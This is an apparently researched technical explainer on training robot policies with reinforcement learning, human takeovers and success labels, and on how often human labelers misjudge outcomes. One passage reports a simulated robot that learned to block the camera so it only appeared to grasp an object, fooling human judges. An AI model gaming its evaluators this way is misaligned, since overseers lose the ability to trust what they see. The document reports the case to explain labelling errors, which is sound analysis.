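A more common way to use advantages is a policy gradient. The algorithm calculates how the log-probability of each recorded action depends on the network's weights, then changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. This requires the probability that the policy gives each action. A language model computes this probability for every word fragment it produces, but a policy based on flow matching, like π\*0.6, does not. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in several small steps until they form a sequence of movements. The network predicts the direction of each shift, and calculating the probability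 of the final movements takes a lot of computation. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it also relies on log-probabilities.

Stored data also create a problem for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. PPO keeps each update small by comparing an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that produced it. It works best with a steady supply of fresh attempts, but Amin and colleagues could not collect new episodes from physical robots after every few updates, and they wanted to keep learning from demonstrations and older policies.

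One experiment compared RECAP with two alternatives on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data for all three. A version of PPO with approximate probabilities needed very tight limits on each update to remain stable, and then performed poorly. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates high-advantage actions more strongly and largely ignores the rest, achieved a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. The comparison covers one task, and RECAP's inventors ran it, although the alternatives benefited from data collected by RECAP's improved policies.

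Humanoid uses PPO with flow-matching policies. Its method adds noise to the steps that turn random numbers into movements, which makes the probability of each step easy to calculate. The company reports that several other published ways of doing this did not perform well enough in its simulations. Its robots also practise around the clock and send new attempts to the training server, which suits PPO. RECAP's approach is therefore a practical choice for learning from large batches of mixed, stored data, but other systems can make policy gradients work under different conditions.

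### What the robots gained from practice

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a pair of stationary arms with three cameras and measured the success rate and the throughput (successful completions per hour). The most informative baseline is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, because it shows what the robot could do before it practised.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected for practice | Result after practice |
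|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300, no corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding 11 types of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
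| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 without corrections and 360 with | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Throughput on the box task fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the robot ran out of time.

The researchers also ran the policies for long periods. According to the paper, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, but on the company's website, Amin and colleagues give the hours as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. In other runs, robots assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory and folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a home. These runs demonstrate endurance, but the success rates come from separate, timed trials.

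The T-shirt experiment is the best evidence that labels can improve a policy without corrections. The robots made 600 attempts on four stations, which at 200 seconds each is at most about 33 hours of robot time, and the 600 labels were the only human judgments of their behaviour. However, the policy already succeeded most of the time before it practised, and the second round mainly made it faster. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the penalty on each time step, which rewards speed and can be measured with a clock. The labels were still necessary, because without them a robot that quickly dropped a crumpled shirt on the pile would have looked efficient.

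Another experiment aimed to remove one specific fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, with no corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. Until that conflict is resolved, the result is weak evidence of what labels can achieve alone.

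### What people still had to do

RECAP relied on people at every stage. They demonstrated each task before practice began, labelled the outcome of every episode and reset the scene for the next one. In all the main tasks except T-shirts and shorts, experts also watched some attempts and took over when the robot made a mistake. For espresso, they watched slightly more than half of all attempts. Training marks every corrective action as positive, whatever advantage the value function would have given it, on the assumption that experts correct well.

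Amin and colleagues state that their system is "not fully autonomous" because it depends on people for labels, interventions and resets. They point to earlier work on automating these jobs and suggest that a higher-level policy could reason about how to reset a scene. They also describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy. The robot finds new solutions only through randomness in its policy or through human interventions, so labels cannot reward a better technique until one of these produces it.

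The study counts episodes but not the hours people spent on each kind of work. Labeling probably took the least time, since every correction required an expert to be watching. The researchers did not train an espresso policy with labels but no corrections, so the doubled throughput is the result of labels and corrections together.

### Labels for parts of a task

Another way to ease the credit problem is to judge shorter stretches of behaviour. A long task succeeds only if all its subtasks do. If each subtask has an outcome of 1 or 0, the label for the whole task is their product:

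full-task label = outcome 1 × outcome 2 × … × outcome N

A robot's chance of completing a whole task is roughly the product of its success rates on the subtasks. If five of six subtasks succeed 95 percent of the time and the sixth succeeds 40 percent of the time, the robot completes the whole task in about 31 percent of attempts. Perfecting the five reliable subtasks would raise that only to 40 percent, but raising the weak one to 80 percent would double it to 62 percent. Practising the whole task spends most of the robot's time on the parts that already work. If an early subtask keeps failing, the robot also rarely reaches the later ones.

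Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, present a method called PARTS (Policy Adaptation with RL on Targeted Subtasks) that practises only the subtasks that keep failing. These bottlenecks typically last 3 to 15 seconds, within tasks of 20 seconds to two minutes. A frozen VLA model, fine-tuned on demonstrations, continues to control the robot throughout. For each bottleneck, a small additional network learns to adjust the VLA model's actions:

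command = VLA action + limit × mask × adjustment

The mask selects which parts of the action the small network may change, and the limit restricts how much it may change them. In a LEGO-sorting task, the bricks were smaller than those in the demonstrations, and the gripper often didn't close far enough to hold them. The network for each arm could change only the gripper opening. It learned to close the gripper further, while the VLA model still controlled how the arms approached, carried and placed the bricks.

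A person watches the robot fail, identifies the bottlenecks and writes a "contract" for each. The contract specifies where the subtask begins, what the small network may adjust, what counts as success and how much the robot may move in each attempt. AI coding agents turn the contract into three programs. One decides when to activate the network, one checks the outcome and one resets the scene if the robot can do so. For the LEGO grasp, success means lifting the brick at least 5 centimetres and holding it for at least one second. The robot then lowers the brick, lets go and tries again.

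Choosing the right criterion takes judgment, because a subtask can appear successful and still ruin the next one. In another task, the robot opens a charging case, inserts two earbuds and closes the case. The first subtask counts as a success only if the lid is open and the robot is holding the case at an angle that allows the earbuds to go in. This is the same problem as with the portafilter. RECAP's value function can learn from many labelled episodes that a bad grip leads to failure, whereas in PARTS a person has to recognise the connection and write it into the contract.

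Practising a subtask in isolation can leave the robot unprepared for variation in the full task. To save time, Su and colleagues often reset the scene only to the start of the subtask, so the robot practised from nearly the same position each time. In the full task, the case arrives at slightly different angles. They therefore periodically trained new networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failed ones, then used these networks to collect more data. When they left out this retraining in the earbud task, success fell on both the subtasks and the whole task.

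After 29 minutes of practice at inserting the plug with PARTS, a one-armed robot successfully moved a cable from one router to another in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10. In the LEGO task, 17 minutes of practice raised the share of bricks a two-armed robot sorted in time from 54 to 82 percent. The same robot's success rate on the earbud task quadrupled. The abstract reports that its full-task success rose from 32 to 61 percent across the two tasks, but those figures appear to average two different measures, the share of bricks sorted and the rate of complete success with earbuds. The averages work out if earbud success rose from 10 to 40 percent, so the robot probably still failed at most of its attempts on that task.

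Su and colleagues gave three rival methods the same amount of robot time. On the cable task, the methods succeeded in 4, 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The method with 4 successes did worse than the policy it started from, partly because it updated the whole VLA model, which damaged the model's ability to unplug the cable. The comparison favours PARTS in some respects. It counts the robots' practice time but not the work of writing contracts and reviewing the programs. The researchers also switched off the human interventions that two of the rival methods normally use. The gap between 14 and 19 successes could be partly due to chance.

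Humanoid's results on a bearing-ring task give some independent support for practising only the weakest part of a task. The company reports that after five days of reinforcement learning on picking alone, the robot did the whole task 42 percent faster, moving 412 rings per hour instead of 291. The transfer to the conveyor still worked at the higher speed, although the robot had not practised it.

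Subtask labels are more informative than one label at the end, but they require more judgments. Half an hour of practice has room for 30 one-minute attempts at a whole task, or 120 attempts at a 15-second subtask. In the LEGO and cable tasks, this added no labelling work during practice, because a program could reliably recognise a lifted brick or a seated plug. The earbuds were harder to label because one that has clicked into its slot looks almost the same as one resting on top of the case, and the vision-language model that Su and colleagues used could not reliably tell them apart. A person therefore had to check the program's labels, and also had to pull out each correctly inserted earbud because the robot could not.

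## Takeovers and corrections as judgments

An operator who stands beside a robot to label its episodes can also interrupt one. Suppose the charger tilts as the gripper lowers it towards its slot in the phone box. The operator takes the controls, turns the charger upright and puts it in. This takeover records both the operator's judgment that the attempt was going wrong and the movements that corrected it. It is also time-stamped, so it links the judgment to a few seconds of an episode that may have lasted minutes, whereas a success label applies to the whole episode.

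The takeover also changes the outcome. The box ends up packed, and an operator who then labels the episode a success is partly judging their own work. Training methods differ in which parts of a takeover they use and in what they assume about when people step in.

### Imitating the correction

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, learns from the human's corrections and ignores everything the policy did by itself. In the older DAgger method, a weighted coin toss decided at every time step whether the person or the policy controlled the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver whose steering only works some of the time perceives a lag and may start to overcorrect, and the policy then learns from these distorted actions. They instead gave the driver full control from the moment the driver turned the wheel until the driver pressed a button to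 hand back. The policy then learns to imitate the driver's actions during that stretch along with the original demonstrations.

The method assumes that experts take over whenever the machine leaves the set of situations they consider safe. According to a footnote, the method does not suit settings where experts can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

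They also used the timing of takeovers to set a warning threshold. Their policy was a group of neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver stepped in. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

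### Discounting what came before the takeover

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use both messages. Their system, Sirius, sorts recorded actions into human demonstrations, corrections, the 15 robot actions before each takeover, and all other robot actions. Fifteen actions last about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. The policy imitates all four classes, but with different weights:

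weight = desired share of the class in training / actual share in the recordings

Corrections get a desired share of one half, and actions just before a takeover get zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the other robot actions get the rest. For example, the recordings might contain 30 percent demonstrations, 10 percent corrections, 5 percent actions just before takeovers and 55 percent other robot actions. Each correction would then have a weight of 50/10, or 5, each demonstration a weight of 1, and each other robot action a weight of 20/55, or about 0.36.

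Sirius assumes that a fault begins no more than two seconds before the takeover and that the robot otherwise behaves reasonably. This works when a charger tilts at the last moment. But if a robot picks up a portafilter awkwardly and the operator steps in only when the portafilter fails to lock into the espresso machine, Sirius discards the failed insertion and still imitates the awkward grip.

Over three rounds of deployment and retraining, Sirius had success rates 8 percent higher in simulation and 27 percent higher on physical robots than the best earlier methods. In simulation, its performance fell when the researchers treated the actions before takeovers like any other robot actions. However, only one operator supervised each task, and the physical results come from one training run per method.

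The human-robot team completed the task in every episode because the operator rescued every attempt that was about to fail. That is good for a factory, but it leaves no failed episodes for training a value function. A standard offline reinforcement learning method trained on these recordings did poorly, even with a small penalty for the actions before each takeover.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

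People can often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, but a policy that imitates this learns to brake late, when it should have avoided the situation altogether. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns from the decision to intervene. The robot's last action before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other action receives 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to minimise takeovers. The person's corrections remain in the data as experience, but the policy doesn't have to copy them. RLIF also needs no fixed two-second window, because value estimates can carry the penalty back to earlier actions.

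The method assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot's action is worse than what they would have done:

probability of a takeover = β, if value of the person's action > value of the robot's action + δ

probability of a takeover = 1 − β, otherwise

The values here are the person's own estimates, and the person may be much better at estimating them than at operating the controls. The number δ is the size of fault they tolerate. With β = 0.95, a setting from the researchers' simulations, the person misses 5 percent of the faults that matter and interrupts 5 percent of acceptable actions.

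Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ smaller of (shortfall of the person's judgment, shortfall of the person's skill) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the policy's actions differ from those the person would take or consider best, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The corresponding limit for DAgger includes only the person's shortfall in skill, so a clumsy operator with good judgment is more useful to RLIF than to DAgger. The last term shows how tolerated faults accumulate. If δ = 0.02, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this term is 0.2, ten times a single tolerated fault.

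In simulation, the researchers used scripted supervisors and deliberately made some of them bad at the task. On a two-legged walker, with 100 as the reference score, training with a supervisor that scored about 20 produced an RLIF policy that scored 103 and an HG-DAgger policy that scored 12. RLIF fell to 19 when the same supervisor stepped in at random times, so the timing mattered. But on a one-legged hopper, RLIF still averaged 75 with random takeovers by a similarly weak supervisor, compared with 108 with well-timed ones. Some of the benefit on the hopper must have come from something other than the timing.

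People supervised a physical robot arm on two tasks. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in 20 minutes, including resets and computing time, and succeeded in every test. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 percent success.

### Corrections with a learned success detector

A policy that avoids takeovers may still do the task slowly, or not at all if the supervisor is lenient. HIL-SERL, a system from the same Berkeley laboratory, does not penalise takeovers and uses a trained success detector to supply the reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an operator first steers the robot through the task for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier trained on these examples detects success in camera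 images with more than 95 percent accuracy. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise.

During practice, the operator corrects the robot often at first and less as it improves. The software stores the robot's own actions in one memory and the demonstrations in another, and it copies corrections into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two memories, so corrections make up a larger share of the training batches than of the collected data.

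Luo and colleagues warn operators against long corrections that carry the task all the way to success, because these make the value function overestimate the robot's chances, especially early in training. For example, if a person repeatedly rescues a badly tilted memory card, the value function starts to rate the tilted position highly, even though the robot can't yet recover from it alone.

The robot learned to insert a memory card after 1.5 hours of training and succeeded in every test, while imitation learning with the same amount of human data succeeded in 29 percent. Training it to fit a timing belt over pulleys took six hours and raised success from 2 to 100 percent. Training for the other tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours. On average, these policies completed tasks 1.8 times as fast as the imitation policies.

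These results showed that corrections and a learned success detector can train precise skills on a physical robot within hours. But each task needed its own policy and detector, a script or a person reset the scene, and in several tasks the robot started with the part already in its gripper. One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used no corrections because the movement was too fast for anyone to intervene sensibly.

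HG-DAgger, Sirius, RLIF and HIL-SERL predate the use of VLA models in this kind of training, and their scores are weak evidence of what current robots can do. Researchers still use the methods as components and baselines. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, compares its method with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five physical tasks.

### Sending corrections from a fleet to one policy

When several robots share a VLA model, corrections need to reach it quickly, because a correction is most useful while the policy still makes the mistake it addresses. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that shortens the delay between a correction and the updated policy. Each robot uploads its finished episodes, including any corrections, to a cloud server that trains the shared policy continuously. New weights typically reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot switches to them only between episodes,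 so two versions of the policy never mix in one recording.

The server gives every task an equal share of training. Within a task, it adjusts the balance between older demonstrations and new experience according to how badly the policy currently predicts each, and keeps the share of new experience between 20 and 80 percent. Corrections probably raise that share, since they contain actions the policy would not have taken. SOP does not prescribe a method for learning from takeovers, and has been run with both HG-DAgger and RECAP.

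*Learning while Deploying*, published in May 2026, adds a reinforcement learning method to this system. Wang and colleagues trained one VLA model on eight tasks with 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked groceries in four settings, including a freezer with a door. The other twelve brewed Gongfu tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes. Each of these last four tasks took three to five minutes and had five to eight steps.

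Training began with 652.5 hours of stored recordings. More than half were demonstrations, and 128 hours came from earlier policies' successes and failures. In the remaining 188 hours, operators deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, which produced about 60 hours of new experience across the fleet. Each training batch drew about equally from old and new recordings.

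The system does not penalize a takeover. It stores the correction as ordinary experience, and the only reward is the success label at the end of the episode. If a person rescues an episode and it succeeds, the robot's actions before the rescue can therefore get credit for the success, which is the problem Luo and colleagues warned about. Wang and colleagues reduce one form of this problem. When they train on stored recordings of long tasks, each value target covers the next ten action chunks, or about ten seconds. During live practice it covers only one chunk, because a longer stretch is more likely to include both the robot's actions and a person's.

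### Learning values from a mixture of good and bad attempts

The method trains two value estimators, a critic and a separate value network. The critic predicts how well an episode will go if the robot carries out a particular chunk of actions. The value network takes only the situation as input and predicts the distribution of scores the critic would give to the actions recorded there. It represents this distribution with bins, as RECAP does.

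The critic's training target is

target = reward during the chunk + discount × τ-quantile of the scores in the next situation

The τ-quantile is the score that a fraction τ of the recorded actions do not exceed. Suppose the robot lifts the teapot with a grip that scores 0.3 in seven out of ten recordings, and with a better grip that scores 0.9 in the other three. The average is 0.48, which is neither grip's score. A τ of 0.57 selects 0.3, while a τ of 0.87 selects 0.9 and values the situation as if the robot will use the better grip. Choosing the highest score among all possible actions would be even more optimistic, but it would include actions the robot has never tried, whose scores the critic may get badly wrong.

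The software lowers τ when the value network is uncertain:

τ = base level − 0.3 × uncertainty

Uncertainty runs from 0, when all the probability falls in one bin, to 1, when it is spread evenly over all of them. The base level is 0.6 for stored recordings and 0.9 during live practice, and the software keeps τ between fixed limits.

The discount is 0.9999 per time step. At 30 steps per second, a success that is certain but five minutes away is worth about 0.41. In one successful tea episode, the most likely value rose from about 0.4 at the start to 1.0 at the end. In a failed one, it started at about 0.5 and levelled off near 0.6. The network had learned to track progress through a long task from labels that came only at the end.

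When Wang and colleagues replaced this design with a network that predicts a single number, the average score on the four tasks with many steps fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

### Turning the critic's gradient into training targets

RECAP sorts recorded actions into good and bad. A critic can also show how to improve an action. Its gradient gives how the score would change if any one number in the action chunk rose slightly, so it might show that the gripper should end up a little further to the left. But for a large network, sending the gradient back through every step a flow policy takes to generate an action is unstable and takes a lot of compute.

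Wang and colleagues use a technique called Q-learning with adjoint matching, which gives the policy a separate target for each step. A frozen copy of the policy, trained only on demonstrations, first turns random numbers into a chunk of actions. The software calculates the critic's gradient for the finished chunk, then works backwards through the frozen copy's steps to find which change at each step would have improved the result. The current policy learns to match

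target shift = frozen copy's shift + (σ² / 2λ) × critic's gradient, carried back to this step

where σ is a noise level set for each step. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy. Training is now ordinary prediction of a known target, as in imitation learning, except that the critic has moved the target towards actions it scores more highly. The policy can therefore learn movements slightly different from any in the recordings, but their quality depends on the critic, which depends on the success labels.

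### What the fleet achieved

The study compares the full method with several alternatives that start from the same kind of pretrained model.

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, stored recordings only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method with live practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

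Wang and colleagues call the last figure a 95 percent average success rate, but it combines two measures. Each grocery attempt counts as either a success or a failure. On the long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A robot that fails one step out of six can still score 0.83, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that the robot served tea in 91 percent of its attempts.

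The methods also differed in training data and practice time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms. The new method learned from 316 hours of earlier attempts and deliberate failures that the other methods did not use, but RECAP had two rounds of practice of about 60 hours each, twice as much as the new method. The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 on the long tasks is better evidence that live practice helps, because both policies had the same stored recordings. It doesn't show what the takeovers contributed, since there was no run without them.

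Operators took over whenever they judged it necessary, and trained evaluators scored the final tests. The paper does not specify who labelled the episodes during practice or who reset the scenes. In one eight-hour run, the 16 robots completed 1,604 episodes, which required about 200 success labels an hour.

### When the correction is poor

HG-DAgger scored 0.60 on the tea task, while the policy trained on demonstrations alone scored 0.64. Wang and colleagues suspect that people's corrections varied too much for the policy to imitate them consistently. RECAP marks every correction as good, which carries a similar risk.

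The problem grows with the complexity of the robot. *ROVE* (2026) studies humanoids with dexterous hands, where the operator's position may not match the robot's at the moment of takeover. The operator needs time to adjust, so the recording contains fumbling as well as a useful recovery. *ROVE* therefore treats corrections as data of mixed quality and trains a value function to separate the recovery from the fumbling. The operator can be right that something was going wrong even when their first movements after taking over are not worth copying.

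### What silence means

Sirius and RLIF also learn from the absence of a takeover. Sirius imitates uninterrupted actions, and RLIF gives them the highest reward available. Both treat the lack of a takeover as approval, which is reasonable if one attentive person watches one robot. Liu and colleagues state that Sirius requires constant monitoring.

An operator who divides attention equally among six robots watches each one a sixth of the time. Suppose 10 out of every 100 grasps are faulty and the operator stops every faulty grasp they see. Sirius would remove all ten if the operator watched constantly, but with one-sixth of the operator's attention it removes fewer than two, and about 8.5 percent of the grasps it then imitates are faulty. The filter misses most of the faults, yet the small number of interventions in the log makes it look as if the robot rarely needed correction.

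RLIF can better tolerate lapses in the operator's attention if they are random. The operator then misses every kind of fault equally often, so the worst behaviour still receives the most penalties on average, although learning needs more data. But attention is unlikely to be random. An operator who always watches the robot close the lid but never watches it place the charger teaches the policy to be careful only with the lid.

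RLIF's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this distracted operator either. It requires β, which sets the rates of both missed faults and needless takeovers, to be above 0.5. Someone who catches 95 percent of faults while watching, but watches one-sixth of the time, catches about 16 percent overall, which puts β at about 0.16. In the model of Luo, Dong and colleagues, that person would also interrupt 84 percent of acceptable actions, but a distracted operator interrupts hardly any.

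Late takeovers cause a different error. If the operator needs ten seconds after the problem began to notice it and switch to the right robot, Sirius discards the last two seconds and imitates the eight before them. A longer window would discard those eight seconds too, but it would also discard good actions whenever the operator was quick.

HG-DAgger avoids false approval because it never learns from uninterrupted actions, but it also misses mistakes that nobody saw. Another option is to keep fewer of the episodes without takeovers. Liu and colleagues limited storage to 500 simulated episodes and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. Their policies did as well as or better than policies trained on all the data, which included more than 3,000 episodes in one task. Episodes without a takeover may therefore add little even when someone was watching. A fleet could also record which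 robot the operator was viewing and treat data from the others as unjudged. Neither Sirius nor RLIF makes this distinction.

Success labels can catch faults even when nobody watches the whole attempt. If an unseen fault leaves the box open, the final label is a failure, and the value function can trace the failure back to the fault. This is an advantage of *Learning while Deploying*, where an uninterrupted action gets no reward unless the episode succeeds. The label misses faults that do not affect the outcome, such as a gripper scraping the phone while putting it in the box. An operator may have seen the scrape and let it pass, which is more likely when watching six robots, because every takeover leaves the other five unattended.

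## How much one verdict tells the learner

An operator who missed the scrape enters the same success label as one who watched a flawless attempt. Most of the training methods described so far treat such labels as true. But a verdict is a measurement with an error rate, and how much the learner gains from it depends on how well the learner could have predicted it. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) call a human verdict the label closest to the intended task, but also costly and sometimes subjective or inconsistent.

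### How often people misjudge a robot

One way to estimate human error is to have a second person repeat the labelling. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, collected 6,500 recordings of a policy attempting short tasks in simulated kitchens, such as closing a fridge or placing a mug under a coffee dispenser. Annotators labelled each attempt from images of the start and the end. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 of them and gave the same answer 95.4 percent of the time. If both people make mistakes independently at the same rate e, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

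2e(1 − e) = 0.046

This gives an error rate of about 2.4 percent. The true rate may be higher, because the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both people made.

The kitchen tasks were short, and the annotators had a written standard for completion. Longer recordings give a judge more chances to miss something. *RoboGaze* (2026), a study of AI-generated robot videos lasting 5 to 149 seconds, notes that failures are often brief and local. A hand may pass through a cup for a fraction of a second in an otherwise convincing clip.

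Averaging several people's scores removes much of the random error. For *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight annotators rated 800 videos of simulated robots from 1 to 5. Single raters' scores correlated at 0.82, while the pooled ratings had a reliability of about 0.96, which a ninth rater would have raised by only 0.003. *Eval-Actions* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of ten, though its experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, which made agreement easier. Gains like these require eight or ten people to watch every recording.

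Tiredness probably adds errors, but Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no study that had quantified fatigue in this kind of labelling. They warn that if everyone judges the recordings in the same order, the later ones get systematically worse labels. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful attempts over 15 days, with no more than 160 in a session to limit fatigue.

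Delay is a separate problem because people may take seconds or minutes to answer while the policy keeps changing. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one annotator who didn't follow the usual schedule disrupted a training run.

A moderate rate of random mistakes often does little harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), annotators chose wrongly 5 to 10 percent of the time. Simulated errors at those rates had a minor effect in most games but seriously damaged learning in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player rarely scores.

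### Crowd workers and experts

Labels from untrained people can come close to those of experts if the instructions are good. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. In a test on simulated left turns in traffic, some workers saw only a description of the task. Others also saw five examples that experts had labelled and explained. In a third condition, the researchers also checked the workers against a small set of expert answers and discarded labels from workers who scored below a threshold. Each addition improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98 percent of the time. That figure covers only the labels that passed the filter, so it overstates how well an average worker judged.

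Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on the crowd's choices. Across three driving tasks, these policies succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for policies trained on a script's choices and 70 percent for policies trained on a handwritten reward that combined eight factors. The crowd's labels worked less well for a robot hand. With the simplest reward model and the most dependable learning algorithm, they led to an average score of 49, compared with 53 for the script's labels and 59 for the handwritten reward. All the tasks were simulated, and annotators could see the whole scene clearly.

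### Failures that the camera hides

More annotators don't help if they all look at the same misleading picture. OpenAI's 2017 post about its work with Christiano, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. People judged from a flat image and couldn't tell how far away the hand was. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to show depth.

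This kind of error does more damage than a random one because it rewards the same bad behaviour every time. Ten annotators would probably have agreed that the hand was holding the object, and their agreement would have looked like accuracy.

Some failures also depend on information that the final image lacks. In one of Lyu and colleagues' kitchen tasks, the robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up instead, but the knob still ended within the low range, so a judge has to compare the images from before and after to see the mistake. Brief contacts and slightly too narrow clearances are difficult to see even in video, so *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for safe manipulation, doesn't treat human labels as an error-free reference.

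Camera problems can make recordings of physical robots harder to judge. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) published recordings of 3,118 attempts by seven policies at 12 tabletop tasks. One camera was misaligned and another slightly blurry for six of the seven policies. The operator who labelled the attempts was there in person, but anyone who rechecks the labels has to use those recordings.

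### Mistakes and differences in what people want

Two people can disagree about a robot's success rate without either being wrong. In the study by Selvaraj and colleagues, the operator could label an attempt a success, a failure, or "suboptimal", which meant that it reached the goal with a poor finish. Of 300 attempts at inserting a tool, 54 were successes and 43 were suboptimal. The success rate was therefore 18 percent if suboptimal attempts are counted as failures and 32 percent if they are counted as successes. The published data set gives suboptimal attempts a reward of zero, the same as failures, which would be the wrong choice for a customer who only needs the tool in its slot.

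Asking the same person about the same recording twice can help show why people disagree. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is probably carelessness or doubt. If each person is consistent but they still disagree, they have different standards, or one of them has misunderstood the task. More labels reduce the first kind of disagreement, but averaging over the second kind produces a compromise that may suit nobody.

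Little direct evidence exists on how much robot users differ in what they want. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite a study of language tasks in which the researchers agreed with hired annotators on 38 to 46 percent of items. The researchers agreed with each other on 60 percent of a small subset, so expertise alone doesn't explain the gap. People have less room to disagree about whether a box is closed than about whether a summary is good, but how neatly to fold a shirt is partly a matter of taste.

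Training can keep such differences separate if annotators are asked about each one separately. Yuan and colleagues had annotators compare clips of a simulated two-legged walker on its speed, stride, preferred leg, torso height and likeness to a human. A single policy could then walk faster, take longer strides or hold its torso higher, depending on the strength requested for each attribute. Freeform Preference Learning handles speed and hygiene in a similar way.

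### Why a success label loses information as the robot improves

A correct label adds little if the learner could have guessed it. Information theory measures this in bits. If the robot succeeds with probability p, a label carries on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50 percent, a yes-or-no label carries an average of 1 bit of information, the most it can. At 98.3 percent, or 118 successes in 120 trials, it carries about 0.12 bits. An operator then has to label about eight episodes to supply as much information as one label did at 50 percent, and each episode takes just as long to watch.

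Successes and failures carry very different amounts of information, which the average does not show. At a 98.3 percent success rate, a success carries 0.025 bits, because it is expected, and a failure carries 5.9 bits. The operator spends nearly all their time confirming successes.

Other questions can stay informative for longer. Two successful attempts may still differ in speed or care, so a comparison between them can carry close to a full bit. Sorting successes into three grades, as the two engineers did with their 908 attempts, can carry up to 1.58 bits if the grades are equally common. But these figures are upper limits. An annotator who sees no difference and picks at random gives answers that are perfectly unpredictable but contain no information about the robot.

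Bits also don't measure usefulness for training. A failure label may be very surprising and still not identify which of 3,500 time steps caused the failure.

### When most reported failures are false

Rarity makes mistakes more costly. Suppose an operator mislabels 2 percent of successes and 2 percent of failures, close to the rate estimated from the simulated kitchens. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reported failure is real. With f as the robot's true failure rate and e as the operator's error rate,

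share of reported failures that are real = f(1 − e) / [f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e]

When the robot succeeds half the time, this is

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.98

When it succeeds 98.3 percent of the time, the same operator's reports are much less reliable:

0.017 × 0.98 / (0.017 × 0.98 + 0.983 × 0.02) = 0.0167 / 0.0363 = 0.46

Of 10,000 episodes, 170 would be failures, and the operator would label about 167 of them correctly. The operator would also label about 197 of the 9,830 successes as failures. More than half of the failure labels would therefore be wrong, even though 98 percent of all labels were correct.

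Errors reduce the information in each label too. With equal error rates in both directions, the uncertainty that the errors add has to come off the total:

information about the true outcome = information in the reported labels − information in the errors

| True success rate | Bits per perfect label | Bits per label with 2% errors | Reported failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
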